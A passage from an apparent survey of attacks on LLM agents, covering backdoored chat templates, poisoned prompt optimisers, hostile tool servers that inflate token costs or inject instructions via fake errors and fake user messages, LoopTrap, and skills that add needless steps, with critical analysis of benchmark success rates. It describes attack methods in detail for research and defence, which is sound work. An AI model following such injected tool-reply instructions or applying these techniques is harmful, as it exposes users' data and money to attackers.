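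The attack combined query rewriting with five planted passages, and the system retrieved five passages per query. Across eight models and three question collections, the attacker's wrong answer appeared in 89% to 100% of responses. Planted passages alone succeeded 77% to 100% of the time when the attacker wrote them for the user's exact question, but at most 8% of the time when the attacker didn't know the question. An attacker who can rewrite the query therefore doesn't need to know the user's question in advance.

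The effect of the query change on its own is less clear. Wang and colleagues tested it on three models with a looser measure, which also counts a response as a success if it contains any significant word from the attacker's question. With a clean document collection, the success rate ranged from 0% to 98% and averaged 46%. The paper's overview lists that average next to 98% for the combined attack, but the two figures are not comparable because the 98% is based on the strict measure. For example, a reply saying that the model could not find the director of the attacker's chosen film would count as a success only under the looser measure.

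Users can also easily notice the combined attack. Someone who asks about a Nobel Prize and gets a film director's name will suspect a fault, whereas χmera's false answers at least fit the question. The high rates cover few targets, because Wang and colleagues used one target question per collection.

In an agent, the model usually writes the search query itself, as it did in *a*₁. Text added to *q* could steer the search only if the model included it in that query, and this experiment does not test whether the model would do so.

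*AIP* (2025) describes a related attack in which the attacker posts helpful-looking prompt wording online and users add it to their own queries. It belongs with attacks that use published text, because the attacker chooses the wording in advance and controls no step on the query's path to the model.

### A rewriter inside the model file

The best evidence from tool-using agents involves a less obvious rewriter, the chat template. This small program comes with models that anyone can download, and it arranges the standing instructions and messages into a single text before every model call. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) altered the template but not the model. If the latest user message contains a trigger phrase, the altered template inserts the attacker's instruction ahead of the operator's. Otherwise, it produces the same text as the original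 template.

The template works as a rewriter because it reads the user's request and changes the model's input while the agent is running. It also resembles a published text, since the attacker writes it before any task exists. A reviewer can read its code, just as they can read a script that comes with a skill.

Fogel and colleagues first tested 18 models on factual questions, with a hidden instruction to give plausible but wrong answers. Accuracy fell from 90% to 15% on average. They also tested the trigger phrase with a clean template and the altered template without the phrase, and neither changed accuracy by more than about two points on average. χmera lacks these controls. The drop in accuracy is larger than under χmera's α version, but the models, questions and wording all differ, and the hidden instruction is in a position that models learn to give more authority than a user's message.

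Fogel and colleagues then ran three models as agents on AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, office, messaging and travel tasks. When the task contained the trigger phrase, the agent carried out the attacker's goal in 61% of runs with Mistral-8B, 69% with GPT-OSS-20B and 19% with Qwen3-8B. Without the phrase, the rate never exceeded 0.8%. In most of the runs where the attack failed on Qwen3-8B, the model either considered only the user's task or used up its token allowance while still reasoning, so they do not credit it with better resistance.

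On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, the rate was 83% for Mistral-8B and 34% for GPT-OSS-20B. But GPT-OSS-20B also chose the attacker's tool in 17% of runs without an attack, so the template accounts for only about half of its rate.

A template runs before every model call, so unlike a one-time rewriter, it can react to text that enters the conversation after the user's query. In a test with the web agent browser-use, the trigger was a pair of payment-form labels that the user never typed. They appeared in the conversation when the agent reached the checkout of a mock shop, and the template then inserted an instruction to send the customer's details to the attacker's server. In all four runs that reached the checkout, the agent sent the details, including the card number, and then completed the purchase normally. In three runs that never reached a checkout, it sent nothing.

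The benchmark rates apply only when the trigger phrase is present, and the researchers inserted it themselves. If one user in a hundred wrote the phrase, a 69% success rate would mean about seven hijacked runs in a thousand. An attacker can choose a more common phrase, but this gives the operator more chances to notice something wrong.

### Poisoned prompt optimisers

Some developers also use a language model to rewrite the standing instructions, *c*. Such a prompt optimiser tries the current instructions on a batch of requests, receives a score for each answer and writes an improved version. Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?*, studied attackers who can supply some of the requests or tamper with the scores but do not control the optimiser. A successful attack lasts longer than a change to one query because the new instructions apply to every later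 user.

The researchers used GPT-4.1 as both the optimiser and the model under test, and ran their experiments for 50 rounds. They measured how many of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard collection, the model answered, which was about 7% at the start. They report the highest share in any later round, since a developer might stop at any point.

With harmful requests alone, the share reached at most 5%, because the optimiser reacted to the first batch by writing safer instructions. The share rose to 30% when the attacker also wrote fake scores into the text of the requests, with high marks for the dangerous ones, and to 54% when the attacker controlled the real scores and rewarded harmful answers.

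The effect of harmful requests alone depended on how the developer scored answers. The default score measured helpfulness and evidently also rewarded safe behaviour. When Zhao and colleagues scored only correctness, the same harmful requests raised the share from 8% to 27% without any tampering. The main experiments also used only harmful requests, which is unrealistic for a service with ordinary customers. In a run where only a tenth of the requests came from the attacker, again with fake scores in their text, the share still rose from 8% to 18%.

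## Laboratory experiments on tool replies that multiply an agent's cost

Li and Wang's query rewriter added about one to four calls per run. A hostile server can raise the cost more because it acts at every call and can withhold something the agent needs. Zhou and colleagues built a server that makes an agent request the same result several times, and write thousands of tokens each time, before the server provides it. Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write, and providers bill by the token. The agent usually still answered correctly, but in the most extreme case it wrote 658 times as many tokens as usual.

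### How the server holds back the result

Suppose the hostile server runs `get_hotel`, a tool that normally takes a hotel's name and returns its terms. The server's altered version keeps the tool's name and eventually returns the same terms, but its description specifies two more arguments: a step number and a long list of numbers that serves no purpose. The list adds most of the extra cost, because the model has to write it out token by token inside the call.

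The server checks these arguments to choose among its three replies. If the step number is right and the list is complete, it sends a progress notice and asks for the next step. If the model has shortened the list, for example by writing a range, the server sends a repair request and does not advance the step number. The server releases the hotel's terms only after the last valid step.

These replies resemble those of ordinary tools. Long search results come in pages, slow jobs return a status until they finish, and servers reject incomplete forms with a note on what is missing. An agent that gave up at the first such reply would fail many legitimate tasks. The notices also concern the tool that the model chose for the user's task, so they don't divert it from that task as an injected instruction would. The model has no way to tell that the list is useless, and the user, who gets the right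 terms in the end, sees only a slow answer and perhaps a larger bill.

### From one long answer to several

Operators cap the number of tokens a model may write in a single output. If the cap is M, an attack that provokes one long answer can make the model write at most M tokens, whereas one that provokes *n* long calls can make it write up to *n*M. In the main experiments, M was 16,384 and the server required six calls, so the limit was 98,304 tokens. Llama-3.3-70B wrote 81,830 on average, or about 13,600 per call.

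The bound eventually stops growing if the agent's program keeps the whole history, because everything the model has written must then fit into its context window, the longest text it can take in at once. The window here was 131,072 tokens, or 8M, so about eight full-length calls would fill it. If the program trims old calls, this limit disappears, and only a cap on calls, time or spending would stop the run.

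Zhou and colleagues count only the tokens the model writes, but the model also rereads its earlier calls each time it runs. With six calls of 13,600 tokens each, it reads one call before writing the second, two before the third, and all six before its final message. That makes 1 + 2 + … + 6 = 21 readings, or about 286,000 input tokens. Providers usually charge less for input than for output, and even less for input they have stored from the previous call, so these tokens add less to the bill than the same number of output tokens would.

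The agent also resends text from the server's replies to the model on every later call. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Persistent Billable State* with an agent that fetched a document in three pages and then answered, running the model four times. When the server added 400 tokens of padding to the first page only, every later input was about 400 tokens longer. When it padded all three pages, the excess grew from 404 to 812 to 1,214 tokens over those inputs. For replies of equal length, total input therefore grows roughly with the square of the number of calls.

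### Tuning the wording by tree search

Some models shorten a long list or refuse to write it, so Zhou and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search to find wording that works on a given model. Each node in the tree is a version of the server's text, and each branch makes one of 16 small edits to the argument descriptions, progress notices or error messages. The search starts with edits that get the model to take the steps in order. Once the model does this reliably, the search moves on to edits that get it to write the full list. It tries edits to the repair request only where a model has left something out.

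Each trial run earns a score

*r* = α*s* + β*sl*, with 0 < α ≤ β ≤ 1

where *s* is 1 if the model took the required steps in order and 0 otherwise, and *l* is 1 if its lists reached the target length. Because *l* counts only when multiplied by *s*, a long list earns nothing if the model then stops calling. To decide which version *u* of a parent text *v* to develop next, the search picks the one with the highest value of

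Q(*u*) + C √( ln(1 + N(*v*)) / (1 + N(*u*)) )

Q(*u*) is the average score of the version so far, and N is the number of times the search has tried a version. The second term is large for versions with few trials, so the search does not drop a promising wording after one or two unlucky runs. The constant C sets the weight of the second term.

The attacker does all of this before the victim's run and needs only the ability to run the target model, not access to its internals.

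### Results on six models

The experiments used single-tool requests from two public collections, with 261 requests for 105 tools from ToolBench and 203 requests for 80 tools from BFCL. Zhou and colleagues dropped requests that failed to trigger a tool call in at least two of five trials. The agent was a modified version of Qwen-Agent, an open framework, and the tools returned fixed placeholder values instead of contacting real services.

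The table gives the average number of output tokens per request without and with the attack. The last column gives attack success on ToolBench and BFCL.

| Model | ToolBench tokens | Ratio | BFCL tokens | Ratio | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 260 → 81,830 | 315 | 195 → 77,052 | 395 | 96%, 94% |
| Qwen-3-32B | 638 → 65,273 | 102 | 770 → 67,585 | 88 | 81%, 83% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 634 → 63,694 | 100 | 389 → 67,656 | 174 | 83%, 83% |
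| Mistral Large | 127 → 61,354 | 483 | 87 → 57,255 | 658 | 81%, 78% |
| Llama-DeepSeek-70B | 197 → 65,546 | 333 | 157 → 68,464 | 436 | 79%, 76% |
| Seed-32B | 1,298 → 85,037 | 66 | 950 → 90,298 | 95 | 84%, 92% |

An attack counts as successful only if the agent goes through the long procedure and completes the user's task. With the honest server, the agents completed 84% to 100% of the tasks, 2 to 19 percentage points more than the attack success rates. Zhou and colleagues describe these two rates as close. The gap doesn't show how many answers the attack spoiled, because it also includes any runs in which the model answered correctly without writing the long lists. Completing the task here means using a placeholder correctly, which is easier than dealing with a real service's data.

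A hand-written version of the attack, which withheld the result in the same way but used fixed wording, already averaged 33,000 to 71,000 tokens per request. The tree search raised these averages by a factor of 1.2 to 2.1, but it made more difference to reliability. Success on Qwen-3-32B rose from 51% to 81% on ToolBench, and across all models the gain was 8 to 32 points. A careful attacker could therefore cause most of the token use without any search, at least on models that don't shorten the list.

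Zhou and colleagues also tested Overthink, an earlier attack that adds a decoy puzzle so that the model reasons at length within a single answer. They put the puzzle in the user's request, and no model averaged more than 13,053 tokens. Llama-3.3-70B rose only from 260 to 389 tokens on ToolBench, yet the paper lists Overthink's success rate there as 99.6%. The paper evidently counts much less inflation as success for Overthink than for the server attack, so the two rates are not comparable. A version of Overthink spread over six calls, with an honest server, stayed below 15,500 tokens, so extra calls alone do not add many tokens if the model writes little in each one.

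The researchers ran the models on their own machine, which let them measure energy and memory use. Energy use rose by a factor of 100 to 560, for example from 5.6 to 3,159 watt-hours for Llama-3.3-70B on ToolBench. Use of the key-value cache, the memory where a server keeps its working data for every token of an open conversation, rose from typically under 1% of capacity to between 35% and 74%.

The attack slowed a separate, harmless workload on the same machine to about half its usual speed, with losses of 35% to 66% depending on the model. But the machine was handling up to 25 test queries at a time. A few attacked sessions would make up a much smaller share of the load on a large commercial service, and other customers might not notice them.

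Text filters and safety judges rarely flagged the attack, and budget caps limited its cost without preventing it.

### What the 658-fold figure depends on

The attacked runs were all similar in length, at 57,000 to 90,000 tokens, while the normal runs ranged from 87 to 1,298 tokens. The ratio therefore depends more on how little the agent normally writes than on how well the attack worked. Mistral Large on BFCL has the highest ratio in the table but also the shortest attacked runs.

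If a research agent normally writes 20,000 tokens and calls the hostile tool once, a server that adds 57,000 tokens raises the total to 3.9 times the usual amount. The ratio would be higher for an agent that normally writes less, but the added tokens would cost its owner the same amount, about 57 cents at a hypothetical price of $10 per million output tokens. The number of extra tokens per use of the tool is therefore more useful for setting a budget than the ratio.

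The single-tool tasks may also overstate the attack's effectiveness. A travel agent with access to a second booking site could abandon a server that keeps making further requests, and these experiments do not show how often it would.

Malicious tools can also multiply token use many times over when normal runs are already long. Lee, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Overthinking Loops in Agents*, added 14 malicious tools to the 44 ordinary tools of a coding agent, Qwen-Code. The malicious tools' descriptions and scripted replies contain instructions about which tool to call next, and the last reply sends the agent back to the beginning. On seven programming problems, normal runs used 32,000 to 334,000 tokens, including both input and output. The malicious tools multiplied this by 5.5 to 142, depending on the model.

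These agents could take up to 1,000 turns, far more than the six calls in the other attack, and each turn added to the history that the model had to reread. They also often failed to give the right answer, and some runs on the coding problems used up their budget and produced nothing. In tests with a simpler agent, the scores of three of six models fell from 30–41% to below 10% on a set of programming tasks. A user would notice these failures, but would have little reason to complain about a server that eventually returns the right result. The effect measured outside the laboratory is smaller so far. *Clawdrain*'s skill and script multiplied token use six- to sevenfold.

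### The share that comes from the replies

In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, the attacker's search changes both the argument descriptions and the replies. An ablation, a test that removes one component to see what it contributes, could separate their effects. For example, the researchers could have kept the altered descriptions but released the result after the first call. Neither the main paper nor its appendix reports such a test.

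As a rough estimate from the published averages, if the description alone got Llama-3.3-70B to write one full list and the server then returned the result, the run would take about 13,600 tokens, or 52 times the normal 260. Withholding the result would multiply that by about six. On this estimate, the larger factor comes from the tool description, since the honest tool has no list argument. An attacker could have fixed that text in advance, and a reviewer could read it. The estimate may understate the effect of the replies, because some models might write the full list only after a repair request.

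Zhang and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of the replies. In five of their six attacks, the tool's description stays the same and the attacker controls only one tool's replies, which contain a prompt to continue and either padding or a request for lengthy output. They divided the total input of a session by the input of its first model call. With the most direct attack, the median ratio for Mistral-Large was 4,337, against 24 for ordinary sessions. For Llama-3.3-70B it was 40 against 42, and all nine attacked runs ended within two turns. Replies alone can thus keep some models running for a long time, but this attack failed on Llama-3.3-70B, the model that complied most often in the other study, where the server also changed its tool descriptions. The two studies also worded their attacks differently, so the changed descriptions may not explain why the results differ.

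The highest value on this measure, 14,293, is not comparable with the 658 above because its denominator is the first call of the same session. Even an ordinary GPT-4o session reached 209, and the ordinary sessions also had a different task. Most of the effect disappeared when Zhang and colleagues compared attacked and ordinary runs of four calls each, where the attacked runs cost between 0.88 and 1.31 times as much. This suggests that an attacker who controls only the replies needs to prolong the run, not just pad them.

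A simple way to raise an agent's cost is to return a false error. In one of the attacks in *Bounded Autonomy* (2026), the attacker intercepts a call before it reaches the tool and returns a timeout error with an instruction to retry. This requires no change to the tool's description, but each false error adds only about one more call of ordinary length.

### LoopTrap: persuading an agent that it has not finished

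An agent judges whether its task is complete by reading a history that includes text from tools. In *LoopTrap*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted text in that history, such as a false progress score or a demand for another round of checks, to make the agent believe that work remained. The text can sit in a web page, a skill or the reply of a compromised service. The attacker cannot change it during the run, so it counts as fixed content.

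The first experiment tested ten hand-written strategies on eight models and 60 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. The agents took an average of 2.33 times as many steps as usual, with averages for individual models ranging from 1.31 for GLM-5 to 3.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Mathematical tasks were more resistant than open-ended ones, probably because an agent can check a calculation but can always read one more source on a historical question.

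LoopTrap is a program that adapts the planted text to the target agent. It first tests the agent on four trivial questions, each with and without planted text, to find out what sort of pressure works on it. It then writes text for the specific task, tries it, and revises it if it fails. On average, agents took 3.57 times the usual number of steps and used 3.93 times the tokens, with a peak of 25 times the steps. The program at least doubled the number of steps in 86% of agent-task combinations, compared with 72% for the best hand-written strategy for each model.

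In one example, GPT-4o had to find the two Southeast Asian capitals furthest apart, which normally took about six steps. Generic text about thoroughness led to seven steps. Text that named the capitals and set out phases of checking led to 24, and the agent spent most of them searching site after site for a table of distances. It reached the same answer both times.

The tailored results assume a well-informed attacker. In Xu and colleagues' threat model, the attacker knows only the type of task, but LoopTrap receives the task description and can try 20 rounds of up to three attempts against the same agent on the same task. Someone who publishes a web page can rarely make repeated attempts like this. The tools were also simulated, and the researchers did not measure accuracy, so the number of extra steps may partly reflect how often the simulated pages lacked what the agent was looking for.

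LoopTrap's smaller multiples have several causes, including longer normal runs and extra steps of ordinary length. But planted text can only persuade an agent to keep working, so an agent that already has its answer can ignore the text and stop. By contrast, an agent waiting for a server to release the hotel's terms has to continue, find another source or give up.

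## Benchmarks of hostile tool servers: false results, false errors and injected instructions

The token-wasting server usually returned the right result in the end. An attacker who runs a server can also falsify the result or add instructions to it. The agent may then book the wrong hotel, give away the user's data or change files unrelated to the booking. Most of the evidence comes from benchmarks in which researchers connect an agent to a hostile server, give it ordinary tasks and count how often the attack succeeds.

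### A plausible but false result

The travel company's lie about the €132 hotel in *r*₃ is an attack of this kind. It contains no instruction, so training the model to ignore instructions from tools does not help against it.

Zhao and colleagues built a test server for each of the 12 kinds of attack in their classification. One of these servers attacks through a tool's output. They ran it 15 times on each of ten combinations of a model and a host (the application that runs the agent), and the attack succeeded in all 150 runs. They report that the hosts passed tool output to the model unfiltered and that every model relayed malicious content to the user.

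That result comes from a single server, so it does not show that every type of output attack always works, whether the output contains false information, phishing links or instructions to call other tools. A success rate near 100% would be unsurprising for false information, because repeating a price returned by a tool is the correct behavior when the price is true.

Song and colleagues tested an altered result more directly. A user asked for the price of ether, a cryptocurrency, and received a figure 10% too low. The model had lowered the price itself, following an instruction in the server's tool description to subtract 10%, which came with a reassuring reason. Attacks through descriptions like this one succeeded in 64% of runs, with rates ranging from 10% for Llama-3.1-70B to 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

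These rates are little evidence about false replies, because a hostile server can subtract the 10% itself before it answers. The model then has nothing to refuse, and a reviewer finds nothing wrong in the tool's description. The attacker can also send false replies only rarely. Zhao and colleagues give the example of an investment tool that normally provides accurate analyses, which gives the user good reason to trust it, but at some point strongly recommends buying a particular stock.

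### Instructions with a pretext

A false result can only affect decisions within the user's task. To make the agent do something outside that task, the attacker puts an instruction in the tool's reply and gives the model a reason to follow it.

A hostile server can use a false error as a pretext for requesting private data. For example, when the agent looks up a hotel's terms, the server reports that the lookup failed and will only work once the agent has sent the user's passport number. Agents are supposed to correct failed calls, so the request looks routine.

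The server can also disguise its reply as a new message from the user, saying that the booking can wait and something else is more urgent. The agent's program still delivers this text as a tool reply, but the model may treat it as a user message because of its wording.

A third attack sends the agent to another tool. The server replies that `get_hotel` is no longer available and names a replacement, which requires the user's card details before it shows any terms. The first tool requires no sensitive information, so someone who checks only that tool may miss the attack.

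In *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested all three pretexts. They made 405 hostile tools by changing the names, descriptions, parameters or replies of 304 working tools from popular MCP servers. They combined these with six attacker goals and 65 user tasks in ten areas, such as travel and office work, to produce 2,000 attack cases. The goals included changing a phone number in a file and shutting down a running program. The tools really ran, and for most goals the researchers checked the computer afterwards to see whether the change had happened.

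The benchmark has 12 attack types. Five use one technique and seven combine two. The table shows success rates for the five single-technique attacks and one combination. The averages cover all ten models.

| Attack | What carries it | Average | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posing as the user | Reply | 46% | 0.3% | 47% | 92% |
| False error | Reply | 39% | 1% | 66% | 65% |
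| Instruction in a document | Honest tool's reply | 20% | 30% | 40% | 40% |
| Instruction in a description | Tool description | 20% | 49% | 67% | 3% |
| Unneeded parameter | Parameter list | 77% | 99% | 94% | 95% |
| Referral to a tool with an unneeded parameter | Reply and parameter list | 54% | 75% | 88% | 94% |

On average, instructions in a hostile server's replies worked about twice as often as instructions in tool descriptions. But GPT-5 ignored almost every false error and fake user message, while following about half of the instructions in descriptions. GPT-4o-mini showed the opposite pattern. A developer therefore can't predict how a model will handle one channel from how it handles the other.

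The unneeded-parameter attack had the highest success rate but did the least damage. The hostile tool's parameter list includes a field for the name of the language model, and the agent fills it in. An agent might be more careful with a passport number, but the benchmark does not test this. The attack needs no hostile reply, because the model reads the parameter list before it calls the tool.

GPT-5's 75% for referrals is more worrying. If GPT-5 gave its name to the second tool about as often as in the single test, it must have reached that tool in roughly three-quarters of runs. Notices that one tool has replaced another are common in ordinary software, and following them seems to serve the user's task. So although GPT-5 resisted blunt orders in replies, it was still vulnerable to a plausible referral.

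### What lies behind the averages

The average attack success rate of 20% for instructions in documents probably understates the danger. In this test, the tool works properly, but the attacker has planted text in a file that the agent should read. The attack never succeeded against five of the ten models, but those models also completed no more than 10% of the users' tasks. Zhang and colleagues count a task as completed when the agent has called the tools the task requires, so these five models may seldom have opened the file. Against the other five, the attack's average success rate was 40%, not far below the 48% for fake user messages and 49% for false errors.

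The rates for hostile replies may be too high for agents that can choose between tools, because the agent in the basic tests had no legitimate tool for the job. When it also had the legitimate version, the average rate for false errors fell from 39% to 15% if the hostile tool had a similar name, and to 30% if the hostile tool had an exaggerated description. Agents probably avoided many attacks by choosing the legitimate tool.

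Zhang and colleagues conclude that combined attacks reinforce each other. When the attacker put instructions in both the description and a fake user message, the success rate was 56%, against 20% and 46% for the two separately. But two independent chances of 20% and 46% would already give

1 − (1 − 0.20) × (1 − 0.46) = 57%

so the combination seems to have worked no better than two separate attempts.

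More capable models also tended to be more vulnerable on the benchmark. Turning on Qwen3-8B's reasoning mode raised the share of users' tasks it completed from 51% to 65%, and raised the attack success rate from 47% to 57%. The test's design partly explains this pattern, because most of the attacker's goals also require tool calls, and a model that fails at the user's task may fail at the attacker's for the same reason. Song and colleagues likewise attribute Llama-3.1-70B's low attack success rate in their tests mainly to its poor use of tools. GPT-5 is an exception. It completed 84% of tasks, the second-highest share, but its attack success rate of 37% was slightly below average.

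### One score for security and usefulness

An agent that never calls a tool is safe from hostile servers but useless. Zhang and colleagues therefore combine security and usefulness in a score they call net resilient performance:

NRP = PUA × (1 − ASR)

The score is PUA × (1 − ASR), where PUA (performance under attack) is the share of users' tasks that the agent completes while under attack and ASR is the attack success rate. GPT-5 has the highest score of the ten models, at 0.843 × (1 − 0.372) = 0.53. GPT-4o-mini completed more tasks than Llama-3.3-70B (72% vs. 61%), but attacks on it also succeeded more often (59% vs. 47%), so its score is slightly lower (0.30 vs. 0.33).

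NRP equals the share of runs that are both useful and safe only if the two outcomes are independent. In the test with the unneeded parameter, Llama-3.1-8B completed 46% of tasks and disclosed its name in 46% of runs, for an NRP of 0.25. These are probably the same runs, because a single call both completes the task and discloses the name. The share of runs that were both useful and safe would then be close to zero.

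Another problem is that the overall score multiplies task completion in eight attack types by security in all 12. The researchers could not measure completion in the other four because the hostile tool never does its job. Leaving those four out of both measures would lower GPT-5's score from 0.53 to about 0.48.

NRP also sets a fixed trade-off between security and usefulness. An agent that completes 80% of tasks and falls for 40% of attacks scores 0.48, the same as one that completes 50% and falls for 4%, though a bank would be unlikely to consider them equally good. Because a task counts as complete once the agent has called the right tools, an agent that booked the wrong hotel on false information could still get full marks for usefulness.

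### Instructions hidden in ordinary fields

MCP Security Bench reuses the same few wordings for its hostile replies. Wang and colleagues' benchmark of the OpenClaw assistant likewise has a fixed return template for each of 131 skills. A real attacker can test different wordings before an attack and use the one that works best.

In *Invisible Threats from Model Context Protocol*, Shen, Pan and colleagues (2026) studied a server that users already trust. The server is harmless until its operator or an intruder changes the code that produces its replies. The tool's name and description stay the same, so comparing them with the approved version doesn't reveal the change. Replies still contain the correct weather or booking details, but an ordinary field, such as a summary, now also contains an instruction that reads like part of the result.

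In the hotel run, *r*₂ could contain the right price and terms, along with a note that guests should confirm their booking on the attacker's website. The agent would then pass this on to the user as helpful advice.

To find an effective wording, Shen and colleagues had one language model write candidates and tested them on several other models with a variety of user requests. They kept the candidates that worked most often and improved them over several rounds. The attacker can do all of this before the update, without access to the victims' agents.

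The tests covered four tools and two goals. With the weather and shopping tools, the attack aimed to make the agent recommend the attacker's link. With the travel and shipping tools, it aimed to make the agent email the user's private details to the attacker. Without defences, the tuned text succeeded in 95% to 100% of runs on each of the four models. On Llama-3.3-70B, hand-written text succeeded in only 2%, 2%, 0% and 52% of runs across the four tools, while the tuned text succeeded in at least 98% with every tool. A benchmark with fixed wordings can badly underestimate what a careful attacker would achieve.

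The main experiments used open models from 2024. In a demonstration with GPT-4o in the code editor VS Code, the agent gave an accurate forecast for a Canadian national park and added the attacker's link. The experiments covered only what happens after the update, not how long a server would have to work normally before people trusted it.

### One tool corrupting or collecting another's data

A hostile tool can also interfere with an honest one. Suppose the agent has an honest `search_hotels` tool and a hostile tool described as checking place names before a search. The agent sends the hostile tool "Lisbon" and gets back the name of another town. The honest tool then returns accurate results for the wrong place. A hostile tool described as checking results can also interfere after the search, by returning the honest tool's list with one price changed.

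An attacker in this position can also collect data. If the checking tool has a field for the user's home address, supposedly to confirm the location, the agent may fill it in from earlier messages. The agent also copies other tools' results into its call, which sends them to the attacker.

In *Les Dissonances* (NDSS security symposium, 2026), Li, Cui and colleagues tested how widely this works. They collected 281 tools from LangChain and LlamaIndex, two popular frameworks for building agents, and managed to run 66. For each of these, a program wrote hostile tools that claimed to help with the original tool's input or output. The program then gave an agent suitable tasks and recorded whether the agent called the hostile tool.

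The agent called a hostile helper for 50 of the 66 tools. The helper collected data related to 48 tools and corrupted the input or results of 45. In one run, an agent looking up Netflix's share price received Nike's ticker symbol from the helper. Agents also called a helper even for ticker symbols that the model already knew.

The threshold for these figures is loose, because one success in five rounds was enough and the program tried the helper both before and after the target tool. An attack that worked only 10% of the time would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten such rounds. But for at least half of the LangChain tools that were hijacked at all, the agent called the helper before the target tool in all five rounds. Corruption was less reliable: half of the affected LangChain and LlamaIndex tools showed it in at least two of the five rounds.

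Most of the weakness lies in how agents choose tools, rather than in the 66 target tools that Li and colleagues call vulnerable. Nothing is wrong with a search tool that expects its input in a certain format. The agent selects the hostile tool because of its description, which the tool's author can write in advance, and the tool then controls what it returns.

### A web page that changes the agent's tools

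Lee and colleagues studied the WebMCP attack, in which a hostile script on a web page changes the tools the site offers a visiting agent. For example, an advertising script on a hotel's website could replace the real `book_hotel` tool with one of the same name that sends the guest's details to the attacker.

The researchers tested four tasks: searching articles, reporting sales figures, checking out at an online shop and updating a driver. An attack succeeded if the agent called the hostile tool and task data reached the attacker. Two ways of replacing a tool succeeded in 94% and 100% of runs. But the agent completed only 17% to 18% of the tasks, because the replacement usually stopped the work at the first step. A replacement that forwarded each request to the real tool might avoid this.

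Adding a tool with a misleading description was less reliable but harder to notice. Three versions of this attack succeeded in 36% to 61% of runs, and the agent still completed 81% to 85% of the tasks, so a user who got the expected booking confirmation would have little reason to suspect an attack.

Agents never called a hostile tool when it had a neutral description, but they called it in 87% of runs when the attacker labelled it read-only. The label is meant to indicate that a tool changes nothing, and the tool's author sets it.

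Timing also mattered. In a separate test, replacing a tool always worked if the script acted before the agent's loop began and never worked later. Lee and colleagues explain that the hostile tool has to be in place before the agent first uses the real one. This doesn't explain every failure, since some replacements made before the first call also had no effect. For one of the misleading descriptions, the success rate fell more gradually, from 82% at the start to 28% just before the final step.

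### Older and newer models

| Study | Models tested | What the attacker changed |
|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues, 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.1-70B, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Tool descriptions and outside content |
| Zhao and colleagues, 2025 | GPT-4o, o3, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | All parts of a server |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | GPT-5, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1, three Llama and two Qwen3 models | Names, descriptions, parameters, replies and documents |
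| Shen and colleagues, March 2026 | Two Qwen2.5 and two Llama 3 models, with GPT-4o in a demonstration | Replies only |
| Lee and colleagues, June 2026 | GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash | The tool list and descriptions |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released newer models since these tests, so the rates may not apply to current models. Lee and colleagues tested successors to some of the models in the earlier studies, but with changed tool lists rather than hostile replies. One of their misleading descriptions succeeded in 78% of runs with GPT-5.4 and 38% with Claude Opus 4.6. A version buried in a very long description succeeded in 35% of runs with GPT-5.4 and none with Claude. The newer models were therefore still vulnerable to hostile tools, though some resisted particular attacks completely.

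The host can affect an attack's success rate as much as the model does, so a rate measured under one host may not hold under another. In Zhao and colleagues' tests on GPT-4o, a hostile tool description always succeeded in fast-agent, an open framework, and never in the code editor Cursor. When the researchers used Cursor's standing instructions in fast-agent, the success rate dropped from 100% to 7%.

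### How a hostile server gets connected

All of these success rates assume that the agent already has access to the hostile server or tool. Song and colleagues also examined the steps before the agent gets that access. Three listing platforms accepted their test server, and one of them, Glama, labelled it safe to use.

They then asked 20 people to choose servers for a travel-planning agent from a simulated catalogue. Four of its 13 servers were hostile, which the participants did not know. Fifteen of the 20 picked at least one of the four. This is about what chance would produce, since three servers drawn at random from this catalogue include a hostile one with a probability of

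1 − (9/13 × 8/12 × 7/11) = 71%

and the participants chose 3.15 on average. The descriptions evidently gave them little warning. Even after the researchers revealed that four servers were hostile, only one participant identified all four, and eight found none.

Hostile servers are also easy to produce. Zhao and colleagues wrote a program that assembles them from ready-made parts, and ten tools and ten resources alone give over a million combinations. They used it to make 120 servers, ten for each kind of attack, and ran two security scanners on them. The better scanner recognised only two of the ten servers that attacked through tool output.

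None of this shows how many hostile servers people actually install. Suppose a user picks three servers at random and, if any are hostile, the agent calls one of those in half of its tasks. Suppose also that the attack then works 46% of the time, the benchmark's average for posing as the user. In the simulated catalogue, where three random picks have a 71% chance of including a hostile server, attacks would succeed in about 16% of tasks (0.71 × 0.5 × 0.46). If only one server in 1,000 were hostile, they would succeed in about 0.07% of tasks.

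## Experiments with text that is fixed when published

In experiments, text that attackers finished writing before the task began still raised agents' costs, damaged files and changed decisions, mostly on the kinds of tasks the attackers had prepared for.

### A skill that adds needless steps

Liu and colleagues tested their attack, Convergent Detour Hijacking, on OpenClaw, an assistant that comes with 53 skills. To save input space, OpenClaw first shows the model only each skill's name and a short description. It loads the full instructions, called the body, after the model selects the skill, so the attack has two stages.

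In the first stage, the description has to get the skill selected alongside the honest skills that do the work. If the skill displaced them, the task would fail and the user would notice. The description mentions typical tasks in one field and presents the skill as a coordinator that organises multi-step work and leaves the operations to other skills. The researchers had a language model write candidate descriptions and tried them on five practice tasks per field. They kept the ones the agent selected most often and had the model vary them, usually for two or three rounds.

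In the second stage, the body tells the agent to use other, benign skills. It gives a reason for each one, such as a risk of losing data if the agent skips it, and may require one more check after the main operation. For the hotel booking, a travel coordinator might have the agent consult the weather, the user's calendar and the user's notes before booking, and the calendar again afterward. Each step looks sensible, but none is necessary to find a room under €150. The attacker cannot watch the run and stop the extra steps in time, so the body also sets a fixed limit on their number and tells the agent to return to the user's request.

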